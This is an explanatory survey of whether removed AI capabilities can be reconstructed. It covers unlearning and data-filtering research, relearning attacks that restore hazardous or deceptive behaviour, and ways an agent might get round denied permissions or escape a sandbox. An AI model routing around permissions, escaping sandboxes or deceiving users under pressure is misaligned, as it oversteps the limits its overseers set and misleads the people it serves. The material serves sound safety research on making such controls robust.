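# Can capable AI agents rebuild capabilities that were removed from them?

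## What it means to remove a capability from an AI agent

A structural control limits what an AI system can do by removing knowledge, permissions or contact with other systems. A developer might keep texts on dangerous viruses out of a model's training data, deny an office assistant permission to delete files, or run a program on a machine with no internet connection. These controls appeal to developers because they do not depend on the system having good aims. But a competent system, or a person using one, may be able to regain what the developer removed. How much effort that takes depends on the control and on who is trying.

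The agents discussed here are built around language models, which are programs that predict text. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In the long first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at each step to improve its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Whatever the model has learned about chemistry or French grammar is spread across the weights, so a developer cannot remove it by deleting one section of them. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to teach a house style, or to make the model refuse certain requests. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and fine-tune the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers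 and sell access.

An agent is a language model that a program connects to tools. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that execute code, read and write files and access networks in this way. This loop doesn't change the model's weights. Information the agent finds during a task stays in its context, the running text that the program feeds to the model, and is lost afterwards unless the agent has saved it somewhere.

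### Knowledge, skill and access

A capability is the ability to bring about a result, and it requires knowledge, skill and access. For example, an agent that maintains a shop's website may have to publish a corrected opening time. It needs to know where the page is and what template language the site uses. It needs the skill to edit the page and to notice and repair a broken layout. It also needs write permission on the server and a network connection to it. If the agent lacks any of these, it can't publish the correction.

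Unlearning and pretraining data filtering target a model's knowledge. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Filtering removes the relevant text before training starts, so that the model never learns it. Permissions and sandboxes restrict an agent's access. The usual rule for permissions is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should keep a program's actions from reaching other systems.

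None of these controls removes general skill, and developers have little reason to remove it, since customers pay for it. For some years, though, agents' weak skill provided unplanned protection. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote in its post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often struggled more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. Li, Pan and colleagues similarly wrote in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that a model with plenty of hazardous knowledge may still lack the reasoning ability to combine it in the right order. This protection shrinks as agents improve, so safety depends more on the deliberate controls.

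In the website example, skill can make up for missing knowledge or permission. If the developer had erased the model's knowledge of the template language, the agent could read the manual or work out the syntax from neighbouring pages. If the agent had no permission to edit the live site, it might still edit a drafts folder that a nightly job copies to the live site.

### Removal and suppression

A model that refuses to answer a question usually still has the knowledge to answer it, because refusal training suppresses a capability without removing it. Li and colleagues called refusal training the primary safeguard of its time, but noted that users can bypass it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat the refusal. They argue for unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge itself, because a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge it lacks. The same distinction applies to access.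 An agent instructed not to write to a server is still able to do so, but it loses that ability if the password it needs is taken away.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a model's knowledge has been removed or only suppressed, because ordinary questions get no useful answer in either case. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering, opens with a warning from Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning seldom changes a model's underlying capabilities. According to Jain and colleagues, it instead adds a thin "wrapper" on top, "creating the illusion that they have been modified", and a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task revives them. Many unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning, so a method described by its designers as removal may only suppress knowledge. Researchers can check by testing how easily the knowledge can be brought back.

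### Reconstruction and its cost

Reconstruction means regaining a removed capability from what the control left in place or from what the system can still reach. The reconstruction cost is the training compute, tokens, money or attempts needed to match an otherwise identical system that never lost anything. Parity with that unrestricted system is the finishing line, and anything short of it is partial recovery. If *s*(*c*) is the restricted system's score on some test after someone has spent *c* on restoring it, then

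recovery(*c*) = (*s*(*c*) − *s*(0)) / (*s*\* − *s*(0))

where *s*\* is the unrestricted system's score. The reconstruction cost is the smallest *c* at which recovery reaches 1. Suppose a model scored 50% before unlearning and 25% after it, and a week of further training lifts it to 40%. Recovery stands at 0.6, and all one can say about the reconstruction cost is that it exceeds a week.

Parity is a demanding standard and an imperfect measure of danger, because partial recovery may be enough to do harm and parity with a weak system may be harmless. The comparison also requires an unrestricted version of the model, which for data filtering means training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, giving the filtered and unfiltered versions the same architecture and the same 550 billion tokens of training text. Few can afford that at the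 size of a leading commercial model. Researchers also measure the effort of recovery in different units for different routes. O'Brien and colleagues count steps and tokens of further training, while Marchand and colleagues count the tokens an agent uses and what they cost in dollars.

A control can block reconstruction by making it take more resources than any relevant actor has. It can delay reconstruction, which helps if the developer uses the time. It can also make the attempt visible, for example through a string of denied requests in a log or a strange set of training examples on a provider's server. A person can then step in, but only if someone checks those records. Many arguments about whether a control "works" are about which of these results its defenders had in mind.

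### Who might reconstruct a capability

An outsider who holds the weights has the most freedom. On their own machine, they can fine-tune the model on any text and attach any search tool. The developer's permissions and sandboxes do not apply there, so only the removal of knowledge still limits them. The tamper resistance of that removal is the amount of further training or other modification it withstands. The developer cannot see any of this work. Delaying the outsider also helps less than it would elsewhere, because nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once the public has downloaded it, according to a passage in the International AI Safety Report that O'Brien and colleagues quote.

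Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version of the model without handing over the weights. This training can also cause relearning, the return of unlearned knowledge after a small amount of further training. But because it happens on the company's machines, staff can inspect the examples and refuse a customer. Li and colleagues propose that the company could also apply unlearning after the customer's training, before deploying the new model.

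An ordinary user cannot train the model but can type prompts and paste in documents. The model can use knowledge from the prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. If the user's version of the system has tools, the user can also direct it to search or to try one tool after another.

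The last actor is the agent itself. A deployed agent normally cannot change its own weights, so it cannot use relearning, which is mainly a danger for open-weight models. The agent can look things up, reason its way to missing facts, and use composition, which means combining several permitted tools or steps to reach a result that none of them gives alone. It can also attempt a sandbox escape, which means gaining access to something outside the sandbox that the design should have denied it. The limit on changing weights is somewhat less clear for agents that run training jobs inside AI companies, though being able to launch a training run is still some way from being able to alter the model the agent runs on.

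An agent can rebuild a removed capability without malice. If it meets a "permission denied" message during an honest task and looks for another way, it is doing what its developer trained it to do with every other error message. Marchand and colleagues point out that capable agents' awareness of their tools and environment also makes it possible for them to escape sandboxes. Similarly, the searching, debugging and planning skills that make an agent useful are the ones it needs to rebuild a capability. The question is whether a developer can preserve those skills while keeping the removed capability out of the agent's reach.

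### How competent agents were in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI ability is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, writes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially while judgment lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

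OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, draws on the daily work of the company's own researchers. It estimates that between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks worth two to four hours of human labour, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

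In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam takes such workplace data as evidence against the benchmark curves. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark, while real work is messier. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle internally grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam is probably right that the curves overstate what an agent can do unsupervised in an office. His correction matters less for reconstruction, because much of the work of getting round a missing permission or a missing fact has a clear signal of success (the command runs or it doesn't), and agents are strongest at tasks of that kind. An agent can also try again. If attempts were independent, a 35% success rate would become about 73% over three tries. The true figure is lower, because an agent that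 fails a task once will often fail it again, but retries still favour the agent, since it needs to get past a control only once. These points don't extend to reconstruction that needs taste or slow feedback from a laboratory bench.

### The WMDP benchmark and its limits

A large share of studies on removed knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024, to test whether the knowledge is gone. It consists of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so random guessing scores 25%. The first version had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, describes a set of 3,668: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

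WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. A public list of truly dangerous questions would help an attacker, so the academics and consultants who wrote WMDP chose knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous kind. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues take a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they do not take a high score to show that it is dangerous. Even a low score covers only what the model can produce from its weights, not what an agent could quickly find with a search tool, and a model whose knowledge is suppressed may score as low as one that never had it.

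The questions are also too easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. That is only four points below their own unfiltered model, which they trained on 550 billion tokens, stopping when it reached 50%. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also built a second set of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

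Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of one set of data, the forget set, while preserving performance on another, the retain set. WMDP comes with a forget set of biology and cybersecurity texts, but another problem is that these texts may not contain the answers to many of its questions. *SHRED* (2026), another unlearning paper, reports a rough check that searched the texts for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one of these words appeared for 92.9% of biology questions, but for only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were coincidences, though the check also misses any answer made up only of short words. A method could therefore erase the cybersecurity texts perfectly and still leave the score well above the 25% expected by chance, because the model learned the answers elsewhere.

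*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that most tests of capability removal have used multiple-choice questions rather than free-form ones. A model that can no longer pick the right option might still write a usable paragraph on the subject.

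## Relearning knowledge that unlearning was meant to delete

Researchers can test whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only suppressed it by training the model a little further on text that doesn't contain the answers. If the knowledge is gone, this training should not bring it back. Since 2024 several groups have run versions of this experiment on language models and image classifiers, and in most cases much of the removed material returned, partly because of what the unlearning methods optimise.

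### How the main methods work

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens the usual loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The training algorithm works out the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way.

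Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, takes its steps in the direction of the gradient, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. This is the same as minimising −*L*(forget). Because −log *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, the objective never reaches a point where the model has forgotten enough, and nothing in it protects the model's other abilities. Developers therefore often add a term for the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the resulting method, gradient difference, as

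*L*(gradient difference) = −*L*(forget) + α · *L*(retain)

where a larger α gives more protection to the retained material.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but eases off. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, give its loss for an unwanted response *y* to a prompt *x* as

*L*(NPO) = −(2/β) · log σ(−β*r*), with *r* = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*₀(*y* | *x*)

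Here *p*₀ is the original model's probability, β is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The quantity *r* starts at zero and becomes negative as the response becomes less likely than it was originally. The strength of the push is the derivative of the loss with respect to *r*, which is 2σ(β*r*). It equals 1 at the start, the same as for gradient ascent on the whole response. With β = 1, it falls to about a tenth when the response is 20 times less likely. Tang and Khanna point out that NPO specifies only which response should become unlikely. The probability it takes away can go to any other response, including a close variant of the unwanted one.

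Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with the WMDP benchmark, targets the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Its loss has two parts:

*L*(RMU) = *L*(noise) + α · *L*(keep)

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the first term of RMU's loss function makes the activations for forget-set text at a chosen layer resemble scaled random noise. The second term keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

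All three methods can score well while the information is still in the weights, because gradient ascent and NPO measure the probability of certain outputs and RMU measures activations on certain inputs.

### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu and colleagues considered an adversary who can fine-tune an unlearned model but has neither the original model nor all the data it was trained to forget. They began with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Using gradient ascent, they made a small language model unlearn 200 question-and-answer pairs covering ten of these authors. They then fine-tuned it on some of the same pairs, leaving out every pair that mentioned a chosen book. One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When prompted to complete a sentence about his books, the unlearned model produced "Tensor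 Law". After fine-tuning on pairs that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, it produced *Le Petit Sultan* again.

A second experiment used the Harry Potter novels. The fine-tuning text left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", yet fine-tuning changed the unlearned model's answer about who campaigns for the rights of house-elves from "Emily" to the correct "Hermione Granger". In both experiments, the model produced the missing words more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been light, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder. More relearning didn't always help, since the success rate on TOFU fell after 40 steps.

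Hu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on text that anyone could find or generate. They made a model memorise an excerpt from one of the novels, used gradient ascent or another method to unlearn it, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters. The model then reproduced noticeably more of the excerpt's wording, even though the facts contained none of it.

For WMDP, they fine-tuned on general background from public articles and checked that it contained no direct answers. A language model graded free-text answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows average grades for Zephyr-7B. The last column applies the recovery formula, where 1 means the model matches the original.

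| Method | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 | 0.83 |

The unlearning in these runs used LoRA, a low-compute technique that changes only a small set of added weights. Hu and colleagues found LoRA unlearning especially easy to reverse, but unlearning that changed all the weights could also be reversed. In their gradient ascent example, the grade rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

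A toy experiment suggests how a model can relearn an answer from text that doesn't contain it. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of English first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the lists. When they fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony", it began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again. When the pair had occurred seven times in each list, it returned in every test after the longest relearning run. With three occurrences it returned in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names improbable but left the association between them intact.

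### Telling recovery from new teaching

These results leave room for the objection that the fine-tuning text taught the model something useful, even though it didn't state the answers. Deeb and Roger designed a test to exclude this. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights before unlearning and *U*(θ) the weights after it. The information is gone only if

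*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the unlearned weights would look the same, apart from random variation, if history had gone the other way.

Nobody can directly calculate how much unlearned knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, make the model unlearn all of them, and randomly split them into a training set and a test set. The attacker fine-tunes the model on the training set and is scored on the test set. Since the training facts don't help answer questions about the test facts, any accuracy above chance must come from knowledge still in the weights.

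Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The material to be unlearned included dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The training set had 628 questions and the test set had 157. When unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%, the attacker recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts from pretraining. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. In one series with RMU, the unlearning was so strong that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, but accuracy on the forgotten dates still returned to a high level.

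The 88% is a share of the model's total original accuracy, including what it would get by guessing, so it overstates how much of the lost accuracy returned. Suppose the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 30%. A return to 61.6% would be 88% by this measure but 0.79 by the recovery formula. That would still be a large recovery from a few hundred questions about other facts.

Two checks by Deeb and Roger support the view that the knowledge had stayed in the model. In the first, they took a model that had never seen a set of invented people's birthdays, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In the second, they trained only the first half of a model's layers on birthdays, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so that unlearning could not remove the planted information. Accuracy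 fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of the birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

In one exception, when a model had learned the invented birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, gradient difference and training on wrong answers kept the recovery rate below 35%, although RMU did not. Models may store fine-tuned facts more superficially than facts from pretraining. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first insert facts and then remove them, overstate how well unlearning methods work. Deeb and Roger's test can also miss hidden knowledge, for instance if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model. The test applies only to separate facts, because a skill like programming is hard to split into two halves where learning one doesn't help with the other.

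### Recovery in image classifiers

The best comparison for an unlearned model is one trained without the forget set. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a network on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and chose 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes as the forget set, because a classifier recognises typical aeroplanes whether or not it trained on those particular pictures.

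When a classifier was retrained without the 500 pictures, it labelled slightly under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy on them to a similar level, around 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the classifiers on the retain set alone, which contained none of the 500 pictures. Accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100% for several of the unlearned classifiers but hardly moved for the retrained one, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about the pictures.

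The methods that failed most clearly included random relabelling and circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the material to forget. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network and with a dataset of 100 classes. Recovery was somewhat weaker when they replaced the retain set with pictures the classifier had never seen, so familiar training data appears to trigger recovery more effectively.

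### Why the knowledge returns

Unlearning may be easy to reverse because it barely moves the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the weights before and after unlearning, and found that the methods that were easiest to reverse had generally moved them least. They also tested blends of the two sets of weights in different proportions. Intermediate blends of the original classifier and the retrained one performed badly. Blends of the original and an easily reversed classifier performed well at every proportion, so further training did not have to cross a region of bad performance to return to the original. Distance predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the performance of the blends did.

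Whether unlearning lasts also depends on which directions in the model it changes. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) used principal component analysis, which ranks the directions along which a model's activations vary from most to least. The leading components for the forget set carried content also found in ordinary text, including words such as "the" and "in" and the broad vocabulary of the subject. The minor components responded to details specific to the forget set. When four existing unlearning methods were applied to Llama 3.1 8B, 33 to 41% of the weight change within the components studied was in the 50 leading ones. For a simulated attacker's fine-tuning, the figure was 34%. Unlearning and relearning therefore largely change the same shared directions and leave the minor components, which hold the specific knowledge, mostly untouched.

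The third explanation concerns the text used for relearning. Benign relearning is the return of forgotten material after training on harmless text that doesn't contain it, and researchers had mostly put it down to a shared topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that shared wording matters more. They made a model unlearn facts about ten TOFU authors and then tried to recover the authors' full names. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form of words. To measure similarity of form they used

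Sim(*s*₁, *s*₂) = 1 − *d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) / max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|)

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other and |*s*| is a sentence's length. The set about different authors scored 0.45 for similarity to the target questions, and the set about the same authors scored 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored no names at all. The similarly worded questions restored names after only a few updates.

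Yoon and colleagues trace this to stock phrases. The target answers repeat a formula like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed the formula more strongly than the names themselves. Fine-tuning on similar questions brought the formula back, and the names followed. They also reran an earlier benchmark that had seemed to show that topic matters. When they gave every text the same number of training steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as descriptions of him.

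Wording probably isn't the whole explanation, since Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers also recovered, and images have no syntax. The effect of wording may be a special case of the explanation from shared directions. If unlearning mainly disturbs features common to many texts, any training that repairs those features can bring the specific knowledge back into use. Yoon and colleagues note that companies that sell fine-tuning can reject training examples on a forbidden topic, but can't easily screen out harmless examples by their sentence structure.

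### Relearning a removed behaviour

Tang and Khanna tested whether unlearned behaviour also returns. They studied two reasoning models with 32 billion weights each, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes give false answers under pressure. QwQ-32B correctly answers a neutral question about where Concorde was assembled. If it is instructed to please the user and the user guesses wrong, it works out the right answer in its written reasoning but then endorses the user's guess. In this case, the developer wants to stop the model from answering falsely under pressure while keeping its knowledge.

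PACT fine-tunes the model on the honest answer it gives without pressure, preceded by a short acknowledgement of the pressure. It also trains on legitimate instructions so that the model keeps following them. On questions outside the training set, deception fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model. With NPO, deception in the DeepSeek model was still 25%.

Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive answers undid most of the unlearning. By an automatic count, the rate of false answers after PACT rose from 2.9% to 59.3% in QwQ, compared with 71.1% before unlearning. In the DeepSeek model it rose from 6.8% to 78.6%, above the original 63.1%. Examples built from questions outside the forget set worked about as well or better. The automatic count is somewhat too high. Tang and Khanna audited the results for a closely related method and found a rate of genuine deception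 after relearning of 52% to 69%, below the automatic count but still far above the few per cent left after unlearning.

This attacker trains on the unwanted behaviour itself, so the experiment doesn't separate recovery from new learning as cleanly as Deeb and Roger's does. As a partial check, Tang and Khanna gave the same ten examples to the original models and looked only at questions on which those models had stayed honest. The models then gave in on 44% and 31% of those questions. Some of the apparent relearning is therefore new learning, though the higher rates in the unlearned models suggest that the old behaviour was still easy to recover.

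Harmless training did not bring the deception back. After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, the deception rates were 2.2% and 5.8%. These results look better than those for facts, but the test was mild because honest answers push the model in the same direction as the unlearning did.

### Are the recovered answers real?

A higher multiple-choice score doesn't prove that a model can use the knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) concludes that output formatting explains many reported retrievals better than regained knowledge does. In a 2026 replication, editing the activations of unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B raised their WMDP scores, but only 40 to 47% of the explanations that accompanied the changed answers supported the correct choice. Others contradicted it or were incoherent.

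But only 60 to 63% of the answers that had been correct all along met the same standard. Unlearning had evidently damaged the models' ability to explain their answers, including the recovered ones. The true rate of recovery is lower than the scores, but well above zero.

The objection is strongest for RMU. Hu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice answers after RMU, but they could not get the model to complete sentences correctly. The evidence is better for gradient ascent and NPO because they graded free text, and a model can't produce an answer like the title *Le Petit Sultan* by guessing a letter.

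Another objection is that safety doesn't require complete removal. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient. Hu and colleagues also suggest that prompt filters could block their attack, since relearning changes the model but not the questions. A company that runs the model on its own servers can use such filters, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out. For that person, the main obstacle is the amount of training needed to relearn the information, which in these experiments ranged from ten training steps to a few passes over several hundred questions.

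### Methods that resist relearning better

Yoon and colleagues propose an improvement that takes little extra effort. Before unlearning, they had a language model paraphrase the forget set's questions in many ways, so that unlearning could not succeed by suppressing a single phrase. After 50 unlearning steps on the varied questions, fine-tuning on similarly worded text no longer restored the invented authors' names that the model had been made to forget. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, and its average score on retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. However, the main demonstration uses names inserted by fine-tuning, the kind of knowledge that Deeb and Roger found easiest to remove.

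Siddiqui and colleagues used their finding about distance to design unlearning methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the classifier by training on the retain set. Another uses a loss term that rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, even when the attacker had some of the forgotten pictures. The classifiers that resisted best were also the least accurate on ordinary test pictures, and it is unclear how this trade-off would look in a large language model.

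Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, rehearse the attack during unlearning. They regularly copy the model and train the copy on the forget set, which reactivates dormant knowledge. They then calculate the unlearning step on the copy, where that knowledge is visible to the algorithm, and apply it to the main model. Before applying the step they rescale it to a constant size and filter it weight by weight:

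*g* = *g*ᵤ if *g*ᵤ and *g*ᵣ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

Here *g*ᵤ is the gradient for unlearning and *g*ᵣ is the gradient for the retain set. The filter blocks any change that would make the model worse on retained material.

Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier method that also simulates attacks, by 40% after relearning. In the WMDP runs, they rejected any setting that lowered the MMLU score by more than one percentage point. They compared MUDMAN with a simplified TAR that lacked its first stage, their largest model had only about a billion weights, and they tested only fine-tuning attacks. They say Deeb and Roger's test could settle whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or makes it harder to recover.

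RepSelect, the later method, directs the change towards the minor components. It finds the leading directions *v*ᵢ of the forget-set gradient and shrinks the part of each activation **a** that lies along them:

**a**′ = **a** − Σ (1 − λₘᵢₙ/λᵢ) ⟨**a**, *v*ᵢ⟩ *v*ᵢ

λᵢ measures how prominent a direction is, and λₘᵢₙ is its value for the least prominent direction on the list. A direction ten times as prominent as that one keeps a tenth of its strength. The algorithm treats the gradients at each layer's output in the same way, so the update mainly affects material specific to the forget set.

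Sondej, Yang and Mahdi tested an unlearning method called RepSelect on three language models and five kinds of material, including hazardous knowledge, facts about real people and flattery. The attacker then retrained the models for ten passes on similar examples that didn't overlap with the test. After this retraining, the probability of the forgotten answers was still below its original level, and the remaining drop was 4 to 40 times larger than with the best of five rival methods. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1 to 2% of the original, and an attacker who knew how RepSelect worked gained nothing from that knowledge.

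This is the strongest result for language models here, but the ratio can be misleading because a ratio looks large when the rival's margin is close to zero. Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's general predictions by a small fixed amount, and on the biology material, with Llama 3.1 8B, only RepSelect achieved meaningful unlearning within that limit. A lasting drop also doesn't mean the model is equivalent to one that never learned the material.

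RepSelect also complicates the advice to move the weights as far as possible. In its experiments, longer unlearning runs looked better before an attack but held up worse after it. Moving the weights further may help only when the change is in directions that later training doesn't reverse.

Making a model more resistant can harm abilities that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. Tang and Khanna added a rehearsed attack to a simpler method related to PACT, which increased the computation per step tenfold. Ten deceptive examples then raised the rate of false answers to only 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in the DeepSeek model. The protection failed in QwQ at 25 examples, and it failed in both models against an attack stronger than the rehearsed one. QwQ's adherence to harmless instructions fell from 94.2% to 70.6%, but its scores in school mathematics and general knowledge didn't drop.

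A more drastic approach is to distil the unlearned model into a fresh one, by training a model from random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new model inherits none of the old weights, so knowledge that lies dormant in them can reach it only through those outputs. If relearning is easy because the unlearned weights are close to the original ones, the new model should behave more like Siddiqui and colleagues' retrained classifier than like their unlearned ones. Distillation requires a second training run, however, and it can pass on any hazardous knowledge that the unlearned model still expresses. A developer prepared to train from random weights can also filter the hazardous text out of the training data beforehand, which has so far proved the more robust way to keep knowledge out of a model.

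## Teaching back knowledge that was kept out of training

A model that never trained on a subject has no dormant knowledge of it to revive, so the subject must be taught from the beginning. This should take more text and computation than undoing unlearning. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the effort by training models from scratch with and without the unwanted material, then fine-tuning the models that had trained without it on that material. Filtering the training data usually proved harder to undo than unlearning, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Still, the most expensive full recovery with a reported cost took less than $80 of computing.

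### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues filtered about 410 million web documents in two stages. They had a language model extract technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and after checks for relevance they kept a blocklist of 6,178 terms. In the first stage, a plain text search counted these terms in every document. About 92% of the documents passed and went directly into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the pipeline dropped those above a threshold. Because the text search takes so little computation, the whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

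The classifier is meant to retain harmless documents that the blocklist flags. In tests, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the target documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues still used only the blocklist for the main part of pretraining, where it removed 8.4% of documents. They used the classifier only in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, and for one version of the model they didn't use it there either.

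On the 868 biology questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer choices, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered versions scored 33.9% and 34.7%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about half of the margin above chance. When the choices weren't shown side by side, the filtered versions scored at chance. Filtering had little effect on other knowledge. On the general benchmark MMLU, the version with the classifier scored 44.7%, against 45.7% without filtering. To check whether this version was merely unused to exam questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained it and the unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two percentage points on the biology questions, so the gap between them remained.

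Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that another group had trained on data without toxic text. Fine-tuning these models to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than fine-tuning unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of compliance led them to comply more easily than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can acquire a tone or a readiness to comply without any specialised text, whereas a given scientific fact appears in only a few documents.

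### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or drop each document whole, but many documents mix subjects. For example, one passage in the data for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) is about growing vegetables in water and mentions salmonella once. Even short fragments can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases on English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

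To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. They selected 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule captures whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running the autoencoder on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on its labels and ran that instead.

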